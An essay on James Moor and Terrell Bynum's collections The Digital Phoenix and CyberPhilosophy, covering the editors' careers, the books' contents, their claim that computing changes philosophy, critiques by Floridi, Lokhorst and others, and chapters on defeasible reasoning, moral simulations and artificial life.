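# The Digital Phoenix and CyberPhilosophy: James Moor and Terrell Bynum on how computing changes philosophy

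## What are the two books, and who made them?

*The Digital Phoenix: How Computers Are Changing Philosophy* (1998) and *CyberPhilosophy: The Intersection of Philosophy and Computing* (2002) are collections of essays on computing and philosophy. The American philosophers Terrell Ward Bynum and James H. Moor edited both books, which Blackwell published. Some contributors write programs that reason, to test a theory of reasoning. One asks whether a machine could have experiences, another surveys disputes over who owns software, and several describe how to teach philosophy on the web. The editors argue that computing changes philosophy itself by giving it new subject matter, new methods and new models.

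Philosophers had been writing about computers long before 1998. *What Is the Philosophy of Information?* (Floridi, 2002) cites a 1964 anthology that counted more than a thousand articles on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. In 1978 Aaron Sloman predicted that computers would revolutionize all of philosophy. But they mostly influenced the philosophy of mind. Around 1990, a group of philosophers began to say that computers mattered just as much to the rest of the subject.

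### The computational turn

The "computational turn" is the spread of computers and computational ideas into philosophy as tools, models and topics. A philosopher uses the computer as a tool when running a program to find out what a theory of rational belief implies in a complicated case, and as a model when describing the mind as software running on the brain. The computer is a topic in computer ethics, the study of the moral questions raised by computing technology and its use.

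The wording echoes the "linguistic turn", the twentieth-century movement that recast philosophical problems as problems about language. Later writers usually credit the newer phrase to Leslie Burkholder's *Philosophy and the Computer* (1992), the collection closest to Bynum and Moor's two. In its description of Burkholder's book, the publisher credits the phrase to the opening chapter by the Nobel Prize winner Herbert Simon, who thought philosophy's move towards computing was big enough to deserve a name modelled on the linguistic turn.

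That was a large claim to hang on a book of conference papers. According to Floridi, authors had presented the contents at the first six Computing and Philosophy (CAP) conferences, a series that began in 1986, and most of the papers came from the fourth. The book has six parts: epistemology and metaphysics, philosophy of mind, logic, "algorithmics", ethics, and computer-assisted instruction. The ethics part has two papers, one on whether anyone should be able to own a program and one on the moral responsibility of programmers. The algorithmics part has one. Five pieces, a quarter of the total, are about teaching software. (Floridi gives the total as sixteen essays by twenty-eight authors, and so do others. The publisher's contents list has twenty, and twenty-eight authors fits the longer list better, since it names 26 people and adds an "et al.")

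The phrase "computational turn" stayed in use after *Philosophy and the Computer*, and its meaning widened a little. The book was about what computers do for philosophers. In 2011, the International Association for Computing and Philosophy took the computational turn as the theme of its first meeting. The organisers' call, which appeared as ILLC's *First International Meeting of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy*, described both philosophers using computers to explore traditional questions in new ways and computer scientists whose own work pushed them into philosophical reflection. *Current Issues in Computing and Philosophy*, a volume from a 2007 conference in the Netherlands, also used the phrase for the interaction of the two disciplines, citing Burkholder in a footnote.

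### The editors

Burkholder's book ends with a paper by Mark Bedau and James Moor on Proof Designer, a piece of teaching software. The paper is fairly typical of Moor's career. Moor (1942–2024) studied mathematics, then earned a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at Indiana University in 1972 with a thesis called *Computer Consciousness*. He joined Dartmouth College the same year and stayed, teaching logic, philosophy of mind, and a course on philosophy and computers that regularly drew more students than it could take.

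Moor taught logic without lectures. According to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*, students read the textbook and did the exercises on their own, took a test each class morning, and went over their answers with Moor and student tutors in the afternoon. They moved ahead at their own pace. When the college's president, the mathematician John Kemeny, called Moor in to ask whether a new assistant professor was really teaching a course with no lectures, Moor brought final exams from before and after the change, and the scores had gone up. In 1980 he published a textbook, *The Logic Book*, with Merrie Bergmann and Jack Nelson. It came with its own software.

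Moor researched the Turing test (Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation), other questions in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, and computer ethics, which made his name. His 1985 article *What Is Computer Ethics?* starts from the observation that computers create "policy vacuums" by letting people do things that no existing rule covers. Often people also lack clear concepts for the situation, so the task is to clarify the concepts, formulate a policy and then justify it. *James Moor's Privacy Framework*, a tribute in the journal *Minds and Machines*, describes him as perhaps best remembered for his pioneering work in computer ethics. He edited that journal from 2001 to 2010, including when *CyberPhilosophy* came out.

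Bynum, who was born in 1941, came to computers later and less directly. He studied chemistry and philosophy at the University of Delaware, then did graduate work at Princeton, where he began a biography and translation of the logician Gottlob Frege, published in 1972. At Princeton he also sat in Richard Rorty's seminar while Rorty was trying out articles for an anthology called *The Linguistic Turn*. Rorty's way of comparing whole schools of philosophy impressed him, and he thought there should be a journal for that kind of writing. He expected to start one in a decade or two, but in 1968 an accident and eye surgery kept him on his back for several weeks. Bynum (2011) recalls in *Creating the Journal Metaphilosophy* that he was bored and founded the journal that autumn. He called it *Metaphilosophy*, a word he recalls making up, and meant it for articles on the nature of philosophy and on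 how its branches relate to each other and to other disciplines.

He edited the journal until 1993, for 24 or 25 years (the books' author notes differ). In 1978 he attended a workshop by Walter Maner, the philosopher who had coined the name "computer ethics", and became convinced that the subject needed promoting. He moved to Southern Connecticut State University in 1987 and set up its Research Center on Computing and Society the next year. The university's *Faculty* page now lists him as professor emeritus. He still writes for the journal he edited. The Philosophy Paperboy, a site that tracks new articles, lists one by him from September 2026 on whether ethics can be instilled into AI.

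In the early 1980s Bynum wanted to show other philosophers that computer ethics was a serious branch of applied ethics, so he planned a special issue of *Metaphilosophy* and ran an essay competition to fill it, with a first prize of $500. Moor won with *What Is Computer Ethics?*, which opened the issue in October 1985. Moor and Bynum's first book together came out thirteen years later.

Few of their colleagues were waiting for it. In a comment on Daily Nous' *James Moor (1942-2024)* (2024), Eric Steinhart recalled a time when "most philosophers were extremely hostile to computers". Steinhart had moved from computer science into philosophy in the 1990s with Moor's help, and he contributed to the 1998 collection. He was a protégé writing in grief and may have remembered the hostility as worse than it was.

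### *The Digital Phoenix*

The first book, Bynum and Moor's *The Digital Phoenix* (1998), grew out of a series of presentations at conferences of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body for philosophers in the United States, according to its description on Open Library. Blackwell published it in February 1998, in cooperation with *Metaphilosophy* and the APA's Committee on Philosophy and Computers. One library lists the committee as a third author, alongside Bynum and Moor.

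*The Digital Phoenix* has an introduction and 26 essays in two parts. Part I, the larger, has seventeen chapters on philosophical issues, covering epistemology, philosophy of science, argument and reasoning, metaphysics, philosophy of mind, artificial intelligence, the theory of computation, and ethics and creativity, mostly with two chapters to a topic. Several authors were already well known outside this area, including Paul Churchland and William Lycan in the philosophy of mind and Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent philosophical critic of AI. Each editor also wrote a chapter, Moor on AI and its critics and Bynum on what he called global information ethics.

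Part II, on the profession, has nine chapters and fills about a fifth of the pages. It covers how philosophers teach, do research and keep in touch, including courses on the web, multimedia in the classroom and the APA's internet bulletin board. The last three chapters are APA reports on research, teaching and professional cooperation. Part II probably reflects the influence of the committee, whose charge, as Floridi notes, was mainly practical, to collect and pass on information about how philosophers use computers in their work.

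The Dutch philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst (1999), in a review also titled *The Digital Phoenix*, counted 27 authors. The correct number is 24, because he counted Ron Barnette, Robert Cavalier and Lawrence Hinman twice, as each wrote two chapters in Part II. Lokhorst thought the book was a fine survey that delivered what its subtitle promised, but he liked Part II less because he found much of its material already outdated a year after publication. He wrote that books like this should appear every five years or so, and that, according to Moor, a successor was under way.

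The title is the editors' image for philosophy itself. On Floridi's reading, philosophy resembles a phoenix because it flourishes only by constantly re-engineering itself.

### *CyberPhilosophy*

The successor came out four years later, first as a double issue of *Metaphilosophy* (volume 33, numbers 1 and 2) in January 2002. It opened with a seven-page essay by Moor and Bynum (2002), *Introduction to cyberphilosophy*. Blackwell then published the double issue as a book, and a bookseller's record of *CyberPhilosophy* (2002) gives the date as 12 December.

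The masthead on Floridi's essay in the journal shows that *Cyberphilosophy* (2002) reprints "Nos. 1/2, January 2002", although Open Library's entry traces the book to number 3 of the same volume. The book seems to reproduce the journal's pages unchanged, since Randall Dipert's *The substantive impact of computers on philosophy* (2002) occupies pages 146 to 157 in both. The publisher's blurb calls the papers "previously unpublished". They were new when the journal commissioned or accepted them, but by December its subscribers had had them for most of a year.

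There are sixteen essays besides the introduction, by twenty authors, under five themes.

| Book | Part or theme | Chapters | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Phoenix* (1998) | I. Philosophical issues | 17 | Knowledge, science, reasoning, metaphysics, mind, AI, computation, ethics and creativity |
| | II. Professional philosophy | 9 | Web teaching, multimedia, online resources, APA reports |
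| *CyberPhilosophy* (2002) | Minds | 4 | Brain-like models, folk psychology, teaching, phenomenology and AI |
| | Agency | 3 | Robots and what it takes to be an agent |
| | Reality | 3 | Information, metaphysics, causation |
| | Communication | 3 | Philosophical modelling, an online encyclopedia, cultures online |
| | Ethics | 3 | Methods for computer ethics, its scope, the logic of obligation |

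### What changed in four years

The most visible difference is that *CyberPhilosophy* drops Part II, the separate section on tools, and places chapters on tools among the others. Marvin Croy's essay on teaching technique comes under minds, John Sullins's on LEGO robots in research and teaching comes under agency, and an account of the online *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* comes under communication. Philosophers' use of the web was news in the mid-1990s but much less so by 2002, and chapters that only reported on the latest software had aged badly. Putting the tools next to the problems also suited the editors' thesis better, because if computing changes how philosophers think, it makes little sense to treat the two separately.

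The publisher describes the five themes of Moor and Bynum's second volume as "standard" and says their arrangement emphasises that computing bears on the traditional philosophical enterprise. This overstates how traditional the themes are. Knowledge and science, which filled the first four chapters of the 1998 book, no longer have their own headings, and communication is hardly a traditional branch of philosophy. Agency is an old topic, but the chapters on it are largely about robots, whereas the artificial agents in the earlier book were programs. Ethics, which shared a section with creativity in the first book, now has its own.

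Apart from the editors, nobody who wrote for *The Digital Phoenix* wrote for *CyberPhilosophy*, but both books share contributors with Burkholder's earlier collection. Bedau and Saul Traiger wrote for the first book, and Croy and Richard Scheines wrote for the second. *CyberPhilosophy* also filled some of the gaps in *The Digital Phoenix*. In 1999 Lokhorst had complained that the first book left out Patrick Grim's computer models of philosophical problems and most of the work connecting logic and AI, including deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *CyberPhilosophy* includes a chapter by Grim and one by Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven on deontic logic and computer ethics.

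The subtitle also changed, from "How computers are changing philosophy", which describes influence in one direction, to "the intersection of philosophy and computing", which leaves the direction open. The blurb for the second book says that computing influences all major areas of philosophy "and vice versa". The second book also gave the field a name, cyberphilosophy. In his essay in the same book, Floridi counts the word among the "fashionable" labels for the area and argues that "philosophy of information" would be a better one.

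## How do Bynum and Moor argue that computing changes philosophy?

Bynum and Moor make their case on the first page of *The Digital Phoenix*. Floridi wanted a different name for the field, but he quoted the passage at length in his essay for *CyberPhilosophy*, and again in *Open Problems in the Philosophy of Information* (2004). Bynum and Moor don't lay it out as a formal argument. A reconstruction would run roughly like this:

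1. Major movements in philosophy begin with a few simple but fertile ideas, which give philosophers a new way of looking at their problems.
2. Computing supplies ideas of this kind, in the form of new subject matter, methods and models.
3. These ideas are changing how philosophers understand basic concepts, including mind, consciousness, experience, reasoning, knowledge, truth, ethics and creativity.
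4. So a new philosophical paradigm, or shared framework for posing and solving problems, is emerging.

The conclusion is the least explicit part of Bynum and Moor's argument. They write that a movement which keeps producing interesting results grows into a new paradigm, but they say of computing only that the trend "has been gaining momentum steadily". They strongly imply that computing is growing into a new paradigm in philosophy.

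The argument also has a gap, because Bynum and Moor say that movements start from ideas, but subject matter, methods and models are headings for sorting ideas. "New methods" is not a simple and fertile idea like natural selection. They presumably had in mind ideas such as the algorithm (a procedure that someone can follow step by step without thinking), the difference between a program and the hardware that runs it, and Turing's idealised computer.

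### Subject matter, method and model

Computing is *subject matter* when philosophers study it. For example, they might ask who is responsible if a hospital's program advises against an operation, the patient dies, and nobody on the staff can explain the advice.

Computing is a *method* when a philosopher uses it to do philosophical work. For example, a philosopher who believes a rule for dividing an inheritance is always fair might run the rule on a million invented families and look for absurd results.

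Computing is a *model* when a philosopher uses it to represent something else, which doesn't require using a computer. For example, forgetting a name might be like losing the address of a file rather than the file itself. That would explain why the name can come back an hour later.

These uses overlap. A program that simulates memory is both a method and a model, and it also becomes subject matter as soon as someone asks whether it really remembers anything. Some later writers still separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* (2020) defines its topic as philosophy that uses computers and expressly excludes the philosophy of computers.

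### Computers at work

Bynum and Moor argue that computing is affecting philosophy's foundational concepts. This is a stronger claim than that philosophers now use computers in their jobs, though the two are easy to confuse. The book's description on Open Library includes both, listing changes in how philosophers research, cooperate and teach, and introducing the effect on concepts with "most importantly".

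Nobody disputes the weaker claim, that computers have changed how philosophers work. Floridi observes that the computer revolution affected philosophers as "professional knowledge-workers" before it interested them as a topic. Charles Ess, in *Revolution?*, gives the example of a CD-ROM that finds in minutes every place where Plato uses the Greek word for a steersman, the root of "cybernetics". Finding them by reading might take weeks or even years. Ess thinks the simplest tools, above all email and mailing lists, made the most difference because they let scholars at distant and less prestigious institutions talk to each other directly.

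But email did much the same for historians and chemists, so it is poor evidence of a change specific to philosophy. The search for Plato's steersman is better evidence, since it is at least a method of scholarship, but the reader still has to work out what Plato meant. The stronger claim requires a philosopher to arrive at a question, an argument or a view that would have been hard to reach without computing. The invented families meet that standard if their inventor finds a case among them that leads him or her to give up the rule.

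### The phoenix

The phoenix is a mythical bird that rises renewed from its own ashes. As an image of philosophy, it implies both change and continuity, since the bird that rises is still the same bird. Floridi, who calls the metaphor "felicitous", added in 2004 that philosophy has to re-engineer its questions as well as itself. He thinks a philosophy that tries to be timeless will probably stagnate.

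The image of the phoenix also implies that something has to burn, but on their first page Bynum and Moor describe only a wave of new work travelling through the discipline. Floridi supplies the missing part in his 2002 essay, where he describes what he calls scholasticism, the tendency of any school of philosophy to harden into a fixed set of problems that only its members care about. He compares scholastic philosophers to miners who know how to work only one nearly exhausted mine and refuse to leave it. He was blunter on the Oxford University Press blog in 2014, where he wrote that philosophy was "degrading into self-referential discussions on irrelevancies" and that it was time to reboot it.

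Bynum and Moor argue that computing changes philosophy from outside, unlike the phoenix, which revives itself. Floridi accepts this and lists earlier outside forces, including Christian theology, the scientific revolution and evolutionary theory. Bynum (2010) reasons similarly in *Philosophy in the Information Age*, arguing from the profound effects he thinks the Copernican and Industrial Revolutions had on philosophy to the effects of the information revolution of his own day.

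### The second introduction

The arrangement of *CyberPhilosophy* and the publisher's description of it suggest that Moor and Bynum kept the argument in their short introduction but changed the emphasis. The description again lists subject matter, models and methods, but presents the result as a new area of research.

It is easier to argue that computing has given philosophy a new field than a new paradigm. There is a philosophy of sport, for example, but few people think that sport is transforming philosophy. The blurb still makes the stronger claim, that computing influences every major area of philosophy. Two of the book's contributors, van den Hoven and Weckert, later argued in *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* that philosophy can also influence computing, since careful analysis of a concept such as privacy can lead engineers to design systems more responsibly.

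### Are the ideas fertile, and are they computing's?

The premise that successful movements start from a few fertile ideas is a selective generalisation from history. It may well be true, but many unsuccessful movements start the same way. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, looked very promising in the mid-twentieth century. But according to Floridi, it had failed by the 1980s, as had AI and information theory, to produce a mature and influential programme in philosophy.

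Floridi explains the failure of the philosophy of AI in the 1970s by calling it "premature". Borrowing from a 1972 article by Gunther Stent on scientific discovery, he writes that a discipline is premature if it tries to innovate in more than one of three domains at once: its topics, its methods and its theories. This is awkward for Bynum and Moor, who announce new subject matter, new methods and new models together, and so seem premature by his definition. But Floridi also claims innovation in all three domains for his own philosophy of information, on the grounds that by the late 1980s society and the universities were ready for it. Bynum and Moor could defend their project with the same argument about timing.

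Dipert, in his own chapter of *CyberPhilosophy*, raises a different difficulty. Logic, the theory of computation and the notion of decidability (whether a mechanical procedure can settle every question of a given kind) all came before the modern digital computer and did not depend on it. Turing described his idealised machine in the 1930s, as a piece of mathematical logic. So some of the most fertile ideas came from logicians rather than from computers. This is a stronger objection to the first book's subtitle, *How Computers Are Changing Philosophy*, than to the argument, because the passage on the first page is about "computing", which can include its own theory. The machines also let philosophers run their proposals and see what happened, which the theory alone could not do.

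### The Church-Turing thesis

In the 1998 introduction, Bynum and Moor describe the Church-Turing thesis as the widely accepted claim that "whatever is computable is computable by a Turing Machine". A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Lokhorst objected in his review that "the Church-Turing thesis states no such thing". The thesis covers only what a person could calculate with pencil and paper by following instructions mechanically. It does not settle whether a brain, or some exotic physical process, could compute something that no Turing machine can.

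Bynum and Moor might reply that by "computable" they meant computable with pencil and paper, which would make their sentence imprecise but harmless. Such imprecision has caused trouble elsewhere, though. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Jack Copeland warns that people often misunderstand the thesis, particularly in the philosophy of mind. They typically infer from it that mental processes must be computations, a mistake Copeland calls the Church-Turing fallacy. The mistake is easy to make. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher recalls opening a new encyclopedia in 2006 and being astonished to find a perfect example in his own entry on artificial intelligence.

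Bynum and Moor's argument does not need the stronger version. Questions about who is responsible for a program's advice arise whatever the limits of computation are, and a simulation is useful if it runs. The difference could matter only when computing is used as a model of the mind. If every process that computes anything were equivalent to a Turing machine, a mind that computes would have to be one too, and philosophers would not need further evidence. Without that assumption, "the mind is a computer" is a hypothesis that could lead to useful ideas even if it is false.

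The stronger version would also conflict with one of the book's chapters. Selmer Bringsjord argues there that people can do more than any Turing machine, but the sentence in the introduction, taken literally, makes the "super" computation of his title impossible. In *Two Approaches to the Philosophy of Information*, Floridi treats the misuse of the thesis as an error that philosophers of information are well placed to correct, including when they made it themselves.

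### When has a concept changed?

"Changing the way philosophers understand" a concept could mean a lot or a little. Floridi quotes Steve Torrance's 1984 remark that computing has changed philosophical debates by offering "new theoretical positions to consider, or at least to rebut". By that standard, a philosopher who spends a career arguing that minds are nothing like programs is also evidence for Bynum and Moor. That seems fair, because the question is new and the philosopher has had to say exactly what minds have that programs lack. But the standard is weak, since any much-discussed idea would probably meet it.

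The case for computing's influence is stronger for some of the eight concepts on their list than for others. It was strong for mind and reasoning in 1998, when philosophers had been arguing about machine intelligence for decades. Truth is on the list but has no chapter in the book. Dipert thinks computing has caused some confusion even in the philosophy of mind, because philosophers have conflated computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computing, with physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. Someone could accept either view and reject the other.

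### Sloman's forecast

Sloman made a much more specific prediction than Bynum and Moor's in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978). He wrote that within a few years it would be fair to call philosophers professionally incompetent if they did not know the main developments in AI. He thought teaching ethics, aesthetics or metaphysics without the relevant parts of AI would then be as irresponsible as teaching a physics degree without quantum theory.

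Floridi judged the prediction "inaccurate and over-optimistic", but also "far from unjustified". He thinks Sloman saw a real change coming but misjudged both its nature and the resistance to it. Most attention and funding in philosophy went to the philosophy of language, while thinkers such as Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, remained marginal.

Philosophers' indifference does not strictly refute Sloman, because he predicted how they could fairly be judged rather than what they would do. He might reply that they were incompetent. But he plainly expected the discipline to change, and most of it did not for a long time.

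Bynum and Moor's claim was somewhat more likely to prove right than Sloman's because it relied on computing as a whole, including the internet and the moral problems that came with it. A disappointing decade for AI would not have refuted it. They also gave no date and no standard for success, which makes their claim safer but harder to test, since "gaining momentum steadily" is compatible with almost any later history short of collapse.

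### Is the computer only a microscope?

The most serious objection to putting computers at the centre came from Floridi's essay in *CyberPhilosophy*. In a footnote, Floridi compares the computer to the biologist's microscope and the astronomer's telescope. Biologists need microscopes, but they study living things. Similarly, philosophers use the computer as laboratory equipment, but what matters to them is the structure of information. Moor had read the essay before it went to print, and Floridi thanks him for his comments.

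His alternative, the philosophy of information, has two parts. The first is the critical study of what information is and how people create, process and use it. The second applies informational and computational methods to philosophical problems. This is close to what Bynum and Moor mean by method and model, so he disagrees with them mostly about subject matter.

Floridi gives several reasons for preferring his name:

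- Computation is only one of the things that can happen to information, which people also collect, store, transmit and lose. A philosophy of computation would be like a theory of knowledge that dealt only with perception.
- A discipline needs a question of its own. "What is information?" can do for this field what "What is knowledge?" does for epistemology.
- The name makes room for authors who lived long before computers, such as Plato and Descartes.
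- Information may be more basic than knowledge. Floridi cites Michael Dummett's account of an idea of Gareth Evans, that a person can take in information through the senses without grasping any proposition that expresses it.

"Cyberphilosophy" survives in his scheme as the label for one small branch, the study of how people behave in digital environments.

Bynum and Moor could answer that the microscope is a good analogy for computing as a method but not as a model. Many philosophers have suggested that the mind is a kind of computer, but nobody has used the microscope as a model of the cell. Computers are also an object of study in a way that microscopes are not. The online resources for *Philosophy of Computer Science* include a story about a university dean's prediction, which had not come true, that the computer science department would break up, with the theorists going to mathematics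 and the AI researchers to psychology, linguistics or philosophy.

They could add that information is a shaky foundation. Floridi himself calls "What is information?" the hardest question in his field, and in 2004 he listed six competing approaches to it. Computation, at least the pencil-and-paper kind, has had an exact definition since the 1930s, so it looks like the better starting point if movements begin with a few *simple* ideas.

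Floridi also sees a danger in his own approach. Philosophers can redescribe almost any problem in terms of information, so they may wrongly conclude that the problem is about information. To check, he asks what it would be like for the problem not to be informational at all. The same test would help anyone tempted to call everything a computer. Floridi develops this point in *Against Digital Ontology*, where he distinguishes the view that the universe is a computational system equivalent to a Turing machine from the view that reality is ultimately informational.

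He is probably right that "computers" is too narrow a title for everything the two books contain. But his history of the field doesn't fit the microscope comparison as well. By his account, philosophers changed their minds only after the internet and a generation of computer-literate students and teachers had arrived. In 2004 he wrote that technology often creates "new realities" and does not merely reveal old ones, which is nearly Bynum and Moor's view.

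Bynum moved towards Floridi. His 2010 essay names Floridi and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, as two "philosophers of the Information Age", and considers what each contributed on the nature of the universe, human beings, society and artificial agents. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists a 2016 chapter by Bynum on "the informational nature of reality", in a handbook of the philosophy of information that Floridi edited. This was mostly a change of emphasis. Wiener had been one of Bynum's heroes all along, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* credits Wiener with anticipating parts of Floridi's theory of what exists.

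### Has philosophy got any better?

Computing can change philosophy without improving it. In 2002 Dipert judged that computers had made philosophical work easier but, except in logic, had not yet noticeably raised the quality of philosophical thought, research or teaching. Ess, citing Dipert, thought it "debatable" whether the computer revolution had markedly improved philosophical debate, scholarship or insight.

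Both men contributed to *CyberPhilosophy*, and neither was hostile to it. Dipert thought he could glimpse a new metaphysics based on information and its transformations, which would go well beyond the familiar debates about minds and brains. Their doubts are based on impressions, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could measure philosophical insight.

Bynum and Moor could accept all of this and still maintain that computing changes philosophy. But they also promised "novel and interesting philosophical results", so a change that left philosophy no better would be disappointing. Ess offers them a partial defence. He describes a pattern in which promises of revolution give way to everyday use, and suggests that people stopped talking about a revolution partly because it had succeeded. This is persuasive for email but much less so for insight, which people would still notice after it became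 common.

### Should philosophers follow the fashion?

Lokhorst reviewed *The Digital Phoenix* favourably. At the end, though, he said that the whole world seemed captivated by information technology, and he wondered whether philosophers were wise to join in.

Lokhorst's main example was the logician Arthur Prior, who in the 1950s invented tense logic, a formal system for reasoning about past and future. Prior was interested in ancient and medieval logic and wanted to make room for free will. Computer scientists later used tense logic to reason about programs that run at the same time. Lokhorst thought Prior had done more for computing this way than by thinking about computers. He contrasted Prior with the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University, whose mission statement listed automated theorem proving, machine learning and language technology. He doubted that anything as original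 would come from such a department.

He also cited Donald Knuth, a founding figure of computer science, who gave up email in 1990 after using it for about fifteen years. Knuth explained that email suits people who need to be on top of things, whereas his own role was "to be on the bottom of things". Lokhorst thought this applied even more to philosophers.

Knuth is the weaker example. He gave up email and went on studying computer science, so his case is relevant to how philosophers should spend their time, but hardly to what they should think about. Prior is a better example, though he is one success picked with hindsight, and many people who loved medieval logic invented nothing a programmer could use. His example also supports the publisher's "and vice versa", since the idea came from philosophy and was used in computing.

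Lokhorst would have liked at least one chapter by someone unhappy with the whole development. The book included Dreyfus, but he criticized AI, not philosophers who work with computers. A dissenter could have pressed the question of whether philosophy does best by responding to its own time, which is where Lokhorst and Floridi really differ. Floridi thinks philosophy must do so, or philosophers will end up like miners in an exhausted mine. Yet he concedes that only time will tell whether a mine is exhausted, and in the 1950s few people would have looked for the logic of computer programs in Prior's work.

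## What do the chapters show about computing in philosophy?

*The Digital Phoenix* opens with a chapter by John Pollock, an epistemologist at the University of Arizona who turned his theory of rational belief into a program called OSCAR. It is the book's clearest example of computing as a method. According to Lokhorst, Pollock gave three reasons for writing epistemology as code:

- A program shows whether a theory works at all. Pollock was convinced that most epistemological theories do not.
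- The programmer has to work out the details, which Pollock thought would be good for "a profession that is overly fond of handwaving".
- Philosophers often can't foresee what a theory implies in a complicated situation, but they can run the program and look.

In his 1995 book, Pollock gave a stronger version of the first reason, writing that a theory of rationality cannot be correct unless it can be implemented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* quotes the passage.

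### Changing one's mind by rule

OSCAR's speciality is defeasible reasoning, in which new information can force the reasoner to withdraw a conclusion. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives an example about swans, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A birdwatcher has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white.
2. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that not all swans are white. This gives her a reason to think her conclusion false, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. With good reasons on both sides, she should suspend judgement.
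3. Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is no evidence about swans, since an incompetent ornithologist might be right by accident. It is an undercutting defeater, which takes away her reason for believing Herbert. She should go back to thinking that all swans are white.

If she later sees a black swan in Australia, she has to give up the generalisation, but she can still believe that the earlier swans were white. In a deductive argument, she could not give up the conclusion and keep all the premises.

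A natural rule is to accept an argument unless another accepted argument defeats it. This works at step 3, where nothing attacks Simon's testimony, so the birdwatcher can accept it, reject Herbert's and reinstate her own argument. But at step 2 the two arguments attack each other, so she can't apply the rule to either without first applying it to the other. Pollock needs an extra rule for these standoffs, under which both arguments fail. A programmer would run into this problem at step 2, but an epistemologist writing in prose could easily miss it.

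Henry Kyburg, who wrote the book's second chapter, had published a famous puzzle of this kind in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose, so it seems reasonable to conclude that it will lose. But one of them has to win. Pollock treats this as a standoff among a million arguments and concludes only that each ticket is very unlikely to win. Kyburg instead allowed people to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but denied that they must then believe that all the tickets will lose.

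In his chapter, Kyburg agrees with Pollock that computers give philosophers "a kind of philosophical laboratory", but he rejects some of the principles behind OSCAR and sketches a rival called FLORENCE. Lokhorst points out that Kyburg was also handwaving, since FLORENCE did not exist. Kyburg then asks which program philosophers should prefer if both existed and worked equally well, and suggests that only experiments on computers may answer this.

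This seems optimistic. An experiment could count each program's true and false beliefs, but a bold program would tend to end up with more true beliefs and a cautious one with fewer false ones. Someone would still have to decide how much each result matters, and philosophers were arguing about that long before computers. Pollock's own standard has the same limit, because a theory can run perfectly well as a program and still be wrong.

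Pollock's work did last. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, credit him with one of the first formal systems for inference based on arguments. Pollock recalls that he had a formal theory in 1979 but didn't publish it until 1986, because he knew nothing about AI and thought nobody would be interested. Meanwhile, AI researchers who did not know the philosophical literature were rediscovering defeasible reasoning under another name.

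Pollock also believed that AI needed philosophy as much as philosophy needed AI, but this claim has held up less well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which learned to revise their conclusions through training rather than from a theory of defeaters.

### Artificial agents and logic software

Peter Danielson used computers to test ideas about morality. Lokhorst describes Danielson's chapter as a brief account of how moral behaviour can emerge in populations of simulated agents. Danielson thought that important parts of morality are devices that benefit the agents who have them by making cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail. For example, a group of traders may all do well if everyone is honest, though each does better by cheating. A simulation can show whether traders who deal honestly only with other honest traders will prosper or go broke.

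Danielson used a computer because he distrusted thought experiments in ethics. People run them on "our morally shaped minds", which are bad at following an idea to an unwelcome conclusion. He has a point, but the programmer's intuitions can return when she chooses the payoffs and what the agents can do. The results also matter mainly to people who already think of morality as a useful device. Someone who thinks honesty is a duty even when it puts her at a disadvantage has no reason to change her mind when honest agents do badly.

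The best evidence for Bynum and Moor's stronger claim, that computing leads philosophers to new questions, may come from Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy, two logicians who wrote the programs Tarski's World and Hyperproof for logic courses. In their chapter, they describe how the programs' graphical output inspired them to study inference that uses diagrams instead of sentences, which Lokhorst called "a wholly new area of logic". Lokhorst thought Theodore Scaltsas's Archelogos project, a hypertext database of arguments from ancient Greek philosophy, was useful but used the computer in a "totally routine" way.

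### Artificial life

Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, argues that philosophers should borrow from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes through computer models. One of his examples is Boids, Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking birds. Each simulated bird follows three rules: keep a minimum distance from its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and steer towards their centre. No bird has information about the flock as a whole, yet the birds form a flock that splits in two around a column and rejoins on the other side.

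Bedau uses such models to clarify emergence, the old idea that a whole somehow depends on its parts but is also independent of them. He calls a feature of a system "weakly emergent" if it follows from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulation. This notion is modest because it lets us predict emergent features, as anyone can predict the flock by running Boids long enough. Earlier philosophers had often required such features to be unpredictable in principle.

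Bedau therefore proposes that philosophers use computers for thought experiments about complex systems. Philosophers like to ask what would happen if something were the case, but for such systems they cannot answer reliably by thought alone. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, for example, imagined rewinding the history of life and playing it again. He was confident that each replay would go very differently, and concluded that evolution has no built-in tendency towards complexity. Bedau replies that a general pattern could still appear even if the details differed every time, and that someone would have to simulate many replays on a computer to find out.

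Bedau makes a similar complaint about Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which explains mind, language and morality by natural selection. He writes that Dennett never "puts his model where his mouth is". Bedau accepts that the true explanation of these things will be consistent with natural selection, but he argues that this doesn't show that natural selection explains them, since the true explanation will also be consistent with quantum mechanics, and nobody infers from this that quantum mechanics explains morality.

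This seems too hard on Dennett. Biologists accept many evolutionary explanations based on fossils, genes and comparisons between species, without simulations. A simulation would also show only that natural selection *could* produce a moral sense, and the actual history might have been different. Silverman and Bullock (2004) discuss Bedau's treatment of Gould and raise the more general problem that artificial life has no widely accepted account of why a simulation should count as evidence about real living things.

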